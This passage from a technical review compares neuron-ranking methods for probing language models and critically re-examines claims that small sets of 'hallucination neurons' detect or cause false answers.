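The two interventions differ in size, which may account for much of this contrast. If a neuron averages 1 for one gender and −1 for the other, zeroing it moves it by 1 on average, whereas a shift with a factor of 8 moves it by 16. Such a shift probably takes the neuron far outside its usual range, so the result shows more about what the later layers can respond to than about what they normally do.

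The table shows the results for English tense and Spanish gender in multilingual BERT. Each cell gives the share of predictions with the correct lemma but the wrong tense or gender, at the point where shifting more neurons hardly raised that share. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Probe weights | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
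| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

For Spanish gender, the mean difference had the highest share in all three layers. For English tense, the probe weights did slightly better but needed about twice as many neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested eight pairs of language and attribute in three layers each. The mean difference had the highest share in 19 of these 24 cases and the probe weights in the other five. The mean difference also needed fewer neurons than the probe weights in 20 cases.

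Of the three rankings, the mean difference usually selected the least useful neurons for a probe, but modifying the neurons it selected usually changed the model's output the most. This contrast is Antverg and Belinkov's main evidence that the information a model encodes only partly overlaps with the information it uses. They also conclude that the mean difference tends to select neurons the model uses.

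The ranking also had more side effects. In the Spanish example with 50 neurons, 49% of the predicted words were wrong, and about 12% of all predictions were errors other than a change of gender. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the ranking also selects neurons the model uses for other attributes.

The result also depends on the model. On XLM-R, the mean difference had the highest share in 11 of 24 cases and the probe weights in 8, with ties in the other 5. For English tense in layer 7, the probe weights reached 34% and the mean difference only 9%. Antverg and Belinkov also tested three single-language models, where the mean difference had the highest share in 13 of 24 cases. It did badly on French tense, with 13% in layer 2 compared with 36% for the probe weights.

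The test also favours the mean difference by design, which is a further reason for caution. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its class averages, and for an attribute with two values the mean-difference ranking sorts neurons by exactly that gap. Suppose neuron 1 has a gap of 2 and neuron 2 a gap of 0.5. Intervening on only the top-ranked neuron moves neuron 1 by 16 under the mean-difference ranking, but moves neuron 2 by only 4 under a ranking that puts it first. Because the factor $\alpha_j$ falls with rank, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift for a given number of neurons.

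This is much like the problem of testing a ranking with the probe that produced it. It could explain why the mean difference needed so few neurons and had more side effects. It can't be the whole explanation, since large shifts to neurons that later layers don't use would have no effect, and the probe weights did best on English tense despite smaller shifts. A fairer test would compare the rankings at the same total shift. Zeroing neurons doesn't give the mean difference this advantage, and no ranking was clearly best in that test.

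Gurnee and colleagues also got mixed results when they zeroed single feed-forward neurons selected by their sparse probes. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons, zeroing one neuron for French raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000, zeroing one neuron raised this loss by only 0.2%. Zeroing individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about these facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier and the neurons only respond to it, or that other neurons compensate.

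*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compared two scores on the outputs of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. One score measures what a coordinate encodes by sorting its activations into eight bins and calculating how much the bin reveals about the label. The other measures what the model uses by setting the coordinate to zero and recording how far the log probability of the right answer falls. The paper notes that the two rankings can disagree because the encoding score never involves the model's output.

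### Six methods and a vote

Fan and colleagues compared more methods but did not intervene on the models. They ranked neurons by mean difference, by intersection over union (IoU), by the Gaussian method, and by the weights of linear probes with an L1, L2 or elastic-net penalty. They tested BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLM-R on 20 parts of speech, 3 semantic tags and 10 phrase-structure labels. Each label became a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

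They first showed why they distrust accuracy as a test. The table gives the average accuracy, across all parts of speech and layers, of an unpenalised linear classifier on the top neurons in BERT. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Number of neurons | L2 probe weights | L1 probe weights | Mean difference | IoU | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
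| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The mean difference scores 0.96 on parts of speech, but 100 random neurons reach 0.92. Fan and colleagues attribute the high random scores to the classifier's capacity to memorise. Another explanation is that information about parts of speech is spread so widely that any 100 neurons contain most of it. In either case, high accuracy is weak evidence that a ranking has found special neurons, especially when the sets are large. Fan and colleagues also argue that the classifier gives higher scores to rankings made with similar classifiers, since both probe rankings do at least as well as the mean difference and IoU.

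With no list of correct neurons to compare against, they turned to voting theory. Their hypothesis is that neurons which several methods agree on are more informative than others. They took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and computed two scores:

- The average overlap is a method's mean Jaccard overlap with the other methods.
- NeuronVote takes order into account. The methods give each neuron more points the higher they rank it, the points produce a consensus ranking, and the score is the Jaccard overlap between a method's top neurons and those of the consensus.

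The table shows the averages for parts of speech in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT.

| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agree with one another more than chance would predict, though the Gaussian method's agreement is only modestly above chance. The mean difference has the highest scores in this table. Fan and colleagues describe it as the most consistent method across all layers and models, which holds in most cases. For parts of speech, it had the highest NeuronVote in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer, with the elastic net slightly ahead in layer 1 of BERT. For semantic tags, the mean difference came first in six of the nine.

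The results also varied by layer. From layer 6 to layer 12 of BERT, NeuronVote fell from 0.544 to 0.391 for the elastic net and from 0.545 to 0.395 for L1, but only from 0.550 to 0.515 for the mean difference. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, the L2 probe moved up to second place. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in these layers are highly correlated, which would help the L2 probe because its penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons.

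### What "over 60%" refers to

The abstract of Fan and colleagues reports that the methods share "over 60%" of their rankings when they identify important neurons. The pairwise results for BERT are less impressive:

| Pair of methods | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Elastic net and mean difference | 66% |
| Elastic net and L1 | up to 64% |
| L1 and mean difference | 55% |
| IoU and mean difference | at most 30% |
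| L2 and any other method | at most 29% |
| Gaussian and any other method | not substantial |

Six methods form 15 pairs, and the paper reports an overlap above 60% for only two, both of which involve the elastic net. The main text limits the claim to the best-performing methods, but even among the top three, L1 and the mean difference overlap by only 55% in the layer for which the paper gives a figure.

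These percentages are not directly comparable with the average overlaps in the earlier table, which are Jaccard overlaps. Fan and colleagues define the pairwise figure as a plain intersection, so 66% should be the proportion of neurons two sets share, equivalent to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.49. The highest average overlap, 0.269, is equivalent to a proportion of roughly 42%.

The pairwise percentages may be Jaccard overlaps after all, because the reported overlap for random rankings is less than 3%. For sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, chance would give an average Jaccard overlap of 2.0%, but an average share of 3.9%. If the percentages are Jaccard overlaps, a figure of 66% would mean that the two sets share about 80% of their neurons. Converting the low figures for the L2 and Gaussian methods to shares would raise them too, but the methods would still differ widely.

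### Whether agreement shows correctness

Agreement between methods is good evidence if they make different kinds of errors, but much weaker evidence if they share a bias. Suppose we score each of five methods by its average overlap with the other four. If three are near-copies of one another and the other two overlap with no other method, each near-copy scores about 0.5 and the other two score zero. Adding a fourth near-copy raises the near-copies' scores to about 0.6, although we have learned nothing new about the neurons.

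Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a majority of similar methods can skew the result, and that a method that finds entirely different neurons will score badly even if it is right. Their remedy is to include many methods that differ in theory. They argue that the mean difference, the elastic net and L1 already provide this diversity, since they work differently but select similar neurons.

These three methods are more closely related than they look. The elastic net and L1 probes have the same loss and the same L1 strength, and differ only in that the elastic net adds an L2 term. The mean difference is related to both through the way an L1 penalty selects neurons. When all the weights are zero and the $n$ examples are evenly split between the classes, the slope of the logistic loss for neuron $j$ is

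$$-\sum_i\left(y_i-\tfrac12\right)h_{ij}=-\frac n4\left(\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}\right)$$

The L1 penalty keeps a weight at zero unless the slope is steeper than $\lambda_1$. If we start with a very strong penalty and gradually relax it, the first neuron to get a non-zero weight is therefore the one with the largest mean difference. The same is true of the elastic net, because its L2 term has no slope at zero. With a strong penalty, the three methods therefore pick the same neuron first, but the rankings then diverge because later choices depend on correlations between neurons.

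On raw activations, all three also favour neurons with large activations, so a dimension with extreme values could get votes from each of them for reasons that have little to do with the label. For at least four of the 20 parts of speech, the training set also had fewer examples than a layer has neurons, so a plane could probably have fitted any labels, and the penalty strongly influenced the weights.

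Fan and colleagues also propose a new method, MeanSelect, as a case study. It divides a neuron's mean difference by the range of its activations on examples of the concept. Its NeuronVote for parts of speech was 0.464 in layer 1 of BERT and 0.476 in layer 6, close to the scores of the leading methods. They treat this as a measure of confidence in MeanSelect. But its largest overlap was with the ordinary mean difference, which is the same calculation without the division, so MeanSelect scores well partly because it resembles a method already in the vote.

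Methods with low NeuronVote scores did well on other tests. L2 had a NeuronVote of only 0.362, but its neurons gave the highest accuracy at all four set sizes in Fan and colleagues' table, even though they suggest that L2's neurons may not be the most predictive. The L2 probe's similarity to the test classifier can't fully explain this, because the L1 probe is just as similar and did worse.

The Gaussian method came last in the vote, which used sets of at most 50 neurons. But in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, its ranking was the best of three for small sets, even when they tested the neurons with a linear classifier. Fan and colleagues connect the method's low score to the finding that it memorises words, but that finding concerned the classifier rather than the ranking. The interventions are better evidence against the ranking, since it was usually the least effective at changing the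 model's output.

Low overlap does not prove that two methods disagree about where the information is. Suppose a layer contains 50 distinct pieces of information about a label, and ten near-identical neurons carry each piece. Two methods that each select one neuron per piece would both have an excellent set of 50, but if they chose among the copies at random, they would share five neurons on average. Their Jaccard overlap would be about 0.05, which is lower than the Gaussian method's average in BERT.

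## Hallucination neurons: a sparse-probe claim and its re-examination

Sparse probes have also been used to support claims about larger models and about behaviour with more serious consequences than grammar. In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that the small set of hallucination neurons mentioned earlier can predict when a language model will give a fluent but false answer. They also reported that scaling these neurons up or down changes the model's behaviour. If both findings hold, developers might detect false answers by monitoring a few neurons, and perhaps prevent them by editing those neurons.

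A result like this can support three claims of different strength. Detection only requires that a probe on the selected neurons predicts which answers to new questions are false. A causal effect requires that altering these neurons changes the model's output more than altering other neurons does. Unique location, or strict localisation, requires that no other small set of neurons would do as well. Later studies have mostly confirmed detection, disagree about the causal effect, and give good reasons to doubt unique location.

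### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

Gao and colleagues studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept the questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times without refusing to answer. This gave 1,000 questions of each kind per model. The filter removes answers that are wrong only by chance in sampling, but it also removes questions the model gets right only some of the time, which are probably harder to classify. GPT-4o then marked which tokens of each response contained the actual answer.

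The probe's inputs were contribution scores instead of activations, because a neuron with a large activation has little effect if its output weights are small. The score, called CETT, is the length of the vector that neuron $j$ adds to the hidden state, divided by the length of the layer's whole feed-forward output:

$$\text{CETT}_j=\frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_j\rVert}{\left\lVert\sum_i z_i\,w^{\text{out}}_i\right\rVert}$$

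Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is its vector of output weights. The version of the score described earlier from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* leaves out the denominator.

CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from work on making models faster. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) introduced it to measure how much a layer's output changes when all the neurons that contribute little are dropped. In the formula given in *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024), the numerator is the length of the summed contributions of all the dropped neurons. Dropping about 70% of the neurons in Meta's early LLaMA model gave a CETT of only 0.2 and hardly affected the model's performance.

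For a group of neurons, the score is therefore the relative error from removing them. Scores of single neurons are harder to interpret, because they are not shares of a total. If two neurons write (3, 0) and (−2, 0) to the hidden state, the layer's output is (1, 0) and the scores are 3 and 2. The absolute value also hides the direction a neuron pushes the hidden state. All neurons in a layer share a denominator, so their scores rise together when the layer's output shrinks, which could make the scores of otherwise unrelated neurons correlate.

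Each response gave two sets of scores, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over all other tokens. Only the answer tokens of false responses got the label 1:

| | Answer tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| False response | 1 | 0 |
| True response | 0 | 0 |

(The formula in *H-Neurons* has true and false responses the other way round, but the surrounding text matches this table.)

Gao and colleagues chose these labels to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim, but such neurons can still help a linear probe fit the labels. Suppose neuron 1 is active on all answer tokens and neuron 2 on all tokens of false responses. The label is 1 only when both are active. This is the same problem as the product label with one row missing, where the probe gives both neurons the same positive weight. Neuron 1 would count as a hallucination neuron even though it cannot distinguish a false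 answer from a true one. Testing each selected neuron on answer tokens alone would reveal such cases.

Gao and colleagues fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty and called the neurons with positive weights hallucination neurons. They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA term favours sets of neurons that the model can do without, so if suppressing the final set does little harm to the model's general abilities, that is partly because they selected for it.

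### How well the neurons detect false answers

For the main test, Gao and colleagues used one response per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers. They tested the probe on TriviaQA and on two datasets it had not been trained on, NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* reports that the probe on the selected neurons was more accurate than those on random neurons by about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open.

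The advantage did not hold for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented entities, where the probe was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. Any confident answer to these questions must be false, so a detector that does worse than guessing on them has not found a general sign of hallucination in that model.

Gao and colleagues also applied the probes, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models, which had not been instruction-tuned. The probes still beat guessing by a large margin, which suggests that the signal already exists after pre-training. The selected neurons' weights also tended to change less than those of other neurons during tuning. However, guessing is a weak baseline. The selected neurons would have to beat other neurons to show that they were already special in the base models.

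*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues) repeated the detection experiment on Gemma 3 4B, one of the six original models, and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. On Gemma, the L1 probe kept 9 of 348,160 neurons for TriviaQA, 8 for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open, with held-out AUROCs of 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628. MedGemma's held-out AUROCs were 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612. Because there are so many more neurons than examples, only the held-out scores show how well the probes work, and these are good on TriviaQA and BioASQ but not on NQ-Open.

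Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceed the original gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two kinds of gap are not comparable. Their gap is the AUROC minus 0.5, which is 0.311 on TriviaQA, while the original gap was the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Their TriviaQA probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and false answers) of 0.712, which is 0.212 above chance. They report no detection score for random neurons.

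They also changed the procedure. They labelled whole responses as true or false by matching the text against the correct answer. They used one fixed penalty strength and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Detection therefore still works when the method varies somewhat, but the two studies may not have selected the same neurons.

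### Random neurons and mixed datasets

In a medical study, probes trained on random neurons were competitive with probes trained on top-ranked ones. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, studied three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 21,000 questions per model from four datasets. They recorded the activations of the feed-forward neurons in one layer just after the model processed the prompt, and ranked the neurons by their individual AUROC. They then trained L2 probes on the top $k$ neurons and on $k$ random neurons from the same layer.

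The top-ranked neurons outperformed random sets of the same size only when the sets were small, mostly fewer than 50 neurons. At about 300 neurons, random sets did about as well, much as in the NeuroActiSep experiments. Probes on either kind of set even outperformed the whole-layer probe, which used 11,008 or 14,336 neurons and probably overfitted. A very small set of selected neurons can therefore outperform the same number of random ones fairly easily. This result shows that the selected neurons are more informative than average, but many other neurons may have the same information.

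Vankadaru and colleagues fitted an L1 probe that kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15 to 27% of the layer. The L1 probe of Cavus and colleagues kept at most ten neurons from a whole model. This difference is weak evidence of how widely the signal is spread across neurons, because the number of neurons an L1 probe keeps depends on the penalty strength and the number of examples, and Vankadaru and colleagues used about ten times as many examples.

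The medical detection scores may also simply reflect differences between datasets, which the paper does not rule out. The models gave false answers much more often on some datasets than on others. Meditron was wrong on 74% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical board exam questions, but on only 5% of the automatically generated questions in PubMedQA. A probe that only recognised which dataset a question came from would therefore look like a hallucination detector. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of such a probe, calculated from the paper's counts of true and false answers.

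| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Recognising the dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

Recognising the dataset would account for nearly the whole score for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. Consistent with this, probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached only 0.58 to 0.61 for these two models on the two large sets of exam questions, but 0.79 and 0.86 for Llama. Probes can therefore detect medical hallucination readily in Llama but much less so in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, at least on exam questions.

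The same problem affects the finding about random neurons. Multiple-choice exam questions look very different from questions about research abstracts, and a probe on a few hundred random neurons can surely separate them. The information spread widely through the layer may therefore be partly about the type of question. Repeating the comparison of top-ranked and random neurons within each dataset would settle this.

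### Transfer to other kinds of question

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on one domain and tested them on others, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The six domains were trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Some probes did much worse than chance in a new domain. In Nemotron 4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it tended to rate right answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones.

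Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. However, in several of their tasks the model chooses a label, such as the sentiment of a sentence from financial news, and they count every wrong label as a hallucination. Misjudging a sentence's tone is a different failure from inventing a fact, so we wouldn't really expect the same neurons to predict both. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

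The format of the questions may matter as much as their subject. The best transfer was between law and science, with average scores of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains require structured logical reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice tests. In the medical study, transfer was uneven even though all four datasets share the same broad subject. For Llama, probes transferred well between the two sets of exam questions (0.762 and 0.821), but scored only 0.54 to 0.59 when trained on PubMedQA and tested on exam questions.

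Even within a single bibliographic reference, errors in different fields seem to have separate signals. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to list academic papers from memory and checked each author, title, venue, year and identifier against a database. They then trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 32B to detect errors in each field. AUROC was 0.81 to 0.92 when a probe was tested on the field it was trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on any other field. Wrong years and wrong authors both ordinarily count as fabrications, so this is better evidence than the sentiment task that there is no single hallucination signal.

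### Five checks on the selected neurons

Cavus and colleagues accept that the neurons detect false answers and ask whether they are the only ones that could. They propose five checks that any claim about sparse neurons should pass. The table gives the results of three of them for Gemma 3 4B. (The ten TriviaQA neurons come from a separate run of the same procedure, which is why the number differs from the nine above.)

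| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap between refits | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 neurons that are also among the top L2 neurons | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Every result crosses its warning threshold. Cavus and colleagues describe these thresholds as empirical guidelines, not limits derived from a principle, so the meaning of each number matters too.

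Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a close correlate outside the set. Each neuron's highest correlation ranged from 0.613 to 0.973. A partner with a correlation of 0.973 shares about 95% of its variance with the selected neuron and could replace it with almost no loss, while one with a correlation of 0.7 shares about half and might be a poor substitute. Some of the correlation may come from the shared denominator in CETT. One could test whether the partners are substitutes by removing the selected neurons from the data, refitting the probe and checking whether its AUROC falls.

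For the refits, Cavus and colleagues drew five new training sets from the original one by sampling with replacement. Any two of these share about 40% of the original examples. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 means that two selected sets of equal size share about 64% of their neurons. Two random sets of ten neurons out of 348,160 would almost never share one, so the procedure responds to something real in the data. But a somewhat different training sample would replace about a third of the selected neurons.

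Vaddi and Vaddi got almost the same number but interpreted it differently. When they retrained their probes with five random seeds, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.467, which they took as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. Both readings are correct, because an overlap far above chance supports the claim that the probes detect a signal, but an overlap far below 1 counts against the claim that the signal is located in a unique set of neurons. The effect of the seed is a little surprising. Fitting an L1 probe is a convex problem, so different seeds should give almost the same neurons on the same data with the same penalty. The seeds presumably changed the data split or the choice of penalty strength, or the training stopped too early.

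We should expect the L1 and L2 rankings to differ because the selected neurons have close correlates, so comparing the rankings adds less than it seems to. The comparison does show how much the list of neurons depends on the researcher's choice of penalty. For NQ-Open, changing the penalty replaced all four neurons.

Another check compares the neurons selected for different datasets. On Gemma, the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Three of the neurons selected for Gemma on TriviaQA also appeared in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also in Gemma's BioASQ set, which makes it the best candidate for a more general role.

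Cavus and colleagues report very small p-values for these overlaps, such as 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the four shared neurons. They calculate these values by assuming that all 348,160 neurons are equally likely to be selected. But an L1 probe on unstandardised scores tends to select neurons with large scores, whatever the label, so some overlap would be likely even between probes for unrelated properties. MedGemma also started as a copy of Gemma, so the shared neurons are less surprising than they would be in two models trained separately. A better comparison would be with the neurons that the same procedure selects for a different label.

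### Different neurons, similar predictions

The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open share no neurons, yet a probe trained on either dataset predicts false answers on the other better than chance. The table shows the AUROC for each combination on Gemma 3 4B.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
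| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

We would expect this if many neurons carry the same signal. Suppose the signal is one unit higher on false answers, and each of ten neurons carries it plus its own normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each neuron alone would then have an AUROC of 0.92 on either dataset. With a strong L1 penalty, the probe keeps only one or two of the ten, and chance differences between the datasets determine which. The two probes could share no neurons and still work on each other's data.

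Good transfer between two datasets is therefore not evidence that they involve the same neurons, nor does a lack of overlap suggest that they involve different signals. This also weakens Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion that different domains use different neurons. Their probes fail in new domains, so the selected neurons are not informative there in the same way, but other neurons might be informative in both the original and new domains.

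On new datasets, the probes are mainly useful for ranking answers from least to most likely to be false. The probe trained on BioASQ had a balanced accuracy of 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, which is no better than guessing, because its threshold between "true" and "false" was in the wrong place for the new data. Using such a detector on a new kind of question would require resetting the threshold with labelled examples.

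The medical study gives an even more direct example of different neurons predicting equally well. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the same layer's neurons twice, once by raw activations and once by CETT scores. The two inputs gave nearly the same AUROC in almost all comparisons, usually within 0.003, but the Jaccard overlap between the top 50 neurons was only 0.01 to 0.04. The two top-50 lists shared one neuron in BioMistral, one in Meditron, two in PMC-LLaMA and four in Llama. The top-500 lists shared 45 to 70, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

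Some of the disagreement arises because the two inputs differ by more than scale. The "raw" activations in this study are only the first factor of a gated neuron's activation $\phi(g_j)\,u_j$, while CETT uses the absolute value of the product. Neither measure would detect a neuron that signals a false answer through the sign of $u_j$, for example. Still, a researcher could reasonably use either input to describe what a neuron does, and the two choices would give almost completely different lists of hallucination neurons.

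### Scaling and suppressing the neurons

None of this rules out a causal effect. A set of neurons can influence the output even if other neurons carry the same information. Gao and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations of the selected neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They measured what they call over-compliance in four ways:

- accepting a false assumption in a question
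- adopting a false statement from the text supplied with the question
- giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it
- carrying out a harmful request

The models generally became more compliant as the factor rose, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, the tendency to give in to a doubting user rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal features outside their normal range.

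These tests don't measure how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. Gao and colleagues see hallucination as a form of over-compliance, in which the model answers when it should decline for lack of knowledge. This is plausible, but their labels allow another explanation. If some of the selected neurons respond to answer tokens in general, amplifying them might just make the model more likely to answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is too crude to control hallucination effectively, and that any method must preserve the model's helpfulness.

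In the remaining one of their five checks, Cavus and colleagues measured factual accuracy directly, on 500 questions with five random seeds. They used random neurons from the same layers as a control.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
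| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

They conclude that the selected neurons have a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons. But their significance test, McNemar's test, compared suppression with no intervention. It compares the number of questions that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. The p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, show that suppressing the selected neurons changes accuracy, but not that it has a larger effect than suppressing other neurons.

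The comparison with random neurons is much less clear. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with the selected neurons and by 1.4 points with random ones, a difference of five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected ones, though in the opposite direction. If random neurons can cause changes of this size, a change of one or two points is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special. The p-values may also be too low because of how the seeds were used. A fall of 0.9 points is four or five questions in 500, so the result for MedGemma probably depends on pooling the five runs, which are not independent if they use the same questions.

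Setting the neurons to zero lowered accuracy in both models, although it should have raised accuracy if the neurons cause false answers. One possible reason is that the study counts refusals as wrong answers. Suppression might make the models less compliant, as Gao and colleagues found, and so more likely to refuse. Accuracy would then fall even if the models gave fewer false answers. Alternatively, suppression might slightly damage the models in general. Cavus and colleagues did not test the models' other abilities and say that this is the most important next check. Counting refusals separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

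Two other studies found no effect on factual accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the selected neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the share of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the selected neurons are associated with hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least in such small numbers.

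Vankadaru and colleagues reached the same conclusion after steering the models through the neurons with the highest CETT scores, along the direction in which activations vary most, and along the mean difference between false and correct answers. Altering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the extra effect of the selected neurons was at most about one percentage point. Stronger steering did not help. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls.

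Not all of those 16 tests could have detected an effect. Llama gave only 89 false answers on the automatically generated PubMedQA questions, and the intervention used a fifth of the data, which leaves about 18. The intervention also steered only one layer, whereas Gao and colleagues selected neurons from the whole model. Neurons in different layers can compensate for one another, as in the earlier example of the group for words after "an", so steering one layer may miss an effect that steering several together would reveal. The null results are good evidence against an easy way to correct false answers, but they don't contradict the findings on over-compliance, which concern a different behaviour.

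Chen and colleagues report the result most favourable to the causal claim. Again using CETT scores, they searched the 1.77 million feed-forward neurons of Qwen2.5 32B for those linked to errors in each field of a citation. Their method addresses two of the weaknesses that Cavus and colleagues identified. An elastic-net penalty makes the selection among correlated neurons less arbitrary. Stability selection refits the probe on many subsamples and keeps only the neurons selected repeatedly, which removes those whose selection depends on a particular sample. Amplifying the remaining neurons increased citation errors. Suppressing them improved accuracy, by more in some fields than in others, while suppressing random neurons did not.

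Here the effect is in the direction the theory predicts, and the measured outcome is factual accuracy itself. Stable neurons may be better targets, or citations may be an unusually favourable case because the model has to produce a specific kind of fact in a fixed place. The intervention covers only one model and one task, so it is too early to say which.

Random neurons are also a lenient control, because most are unrelated to the behaviour. Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a stricter control: intervening on neurons outside the selected set that correlate strongly with those inside it. If this had the same effect, the causal claim would still hold, but the selected neurons would be only one of many sets that could support it. If it had no effect, the result would be the first real evidence for unique location, because it would distinguish the selected neurons from others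 that a probe can hardly tell apart from them.
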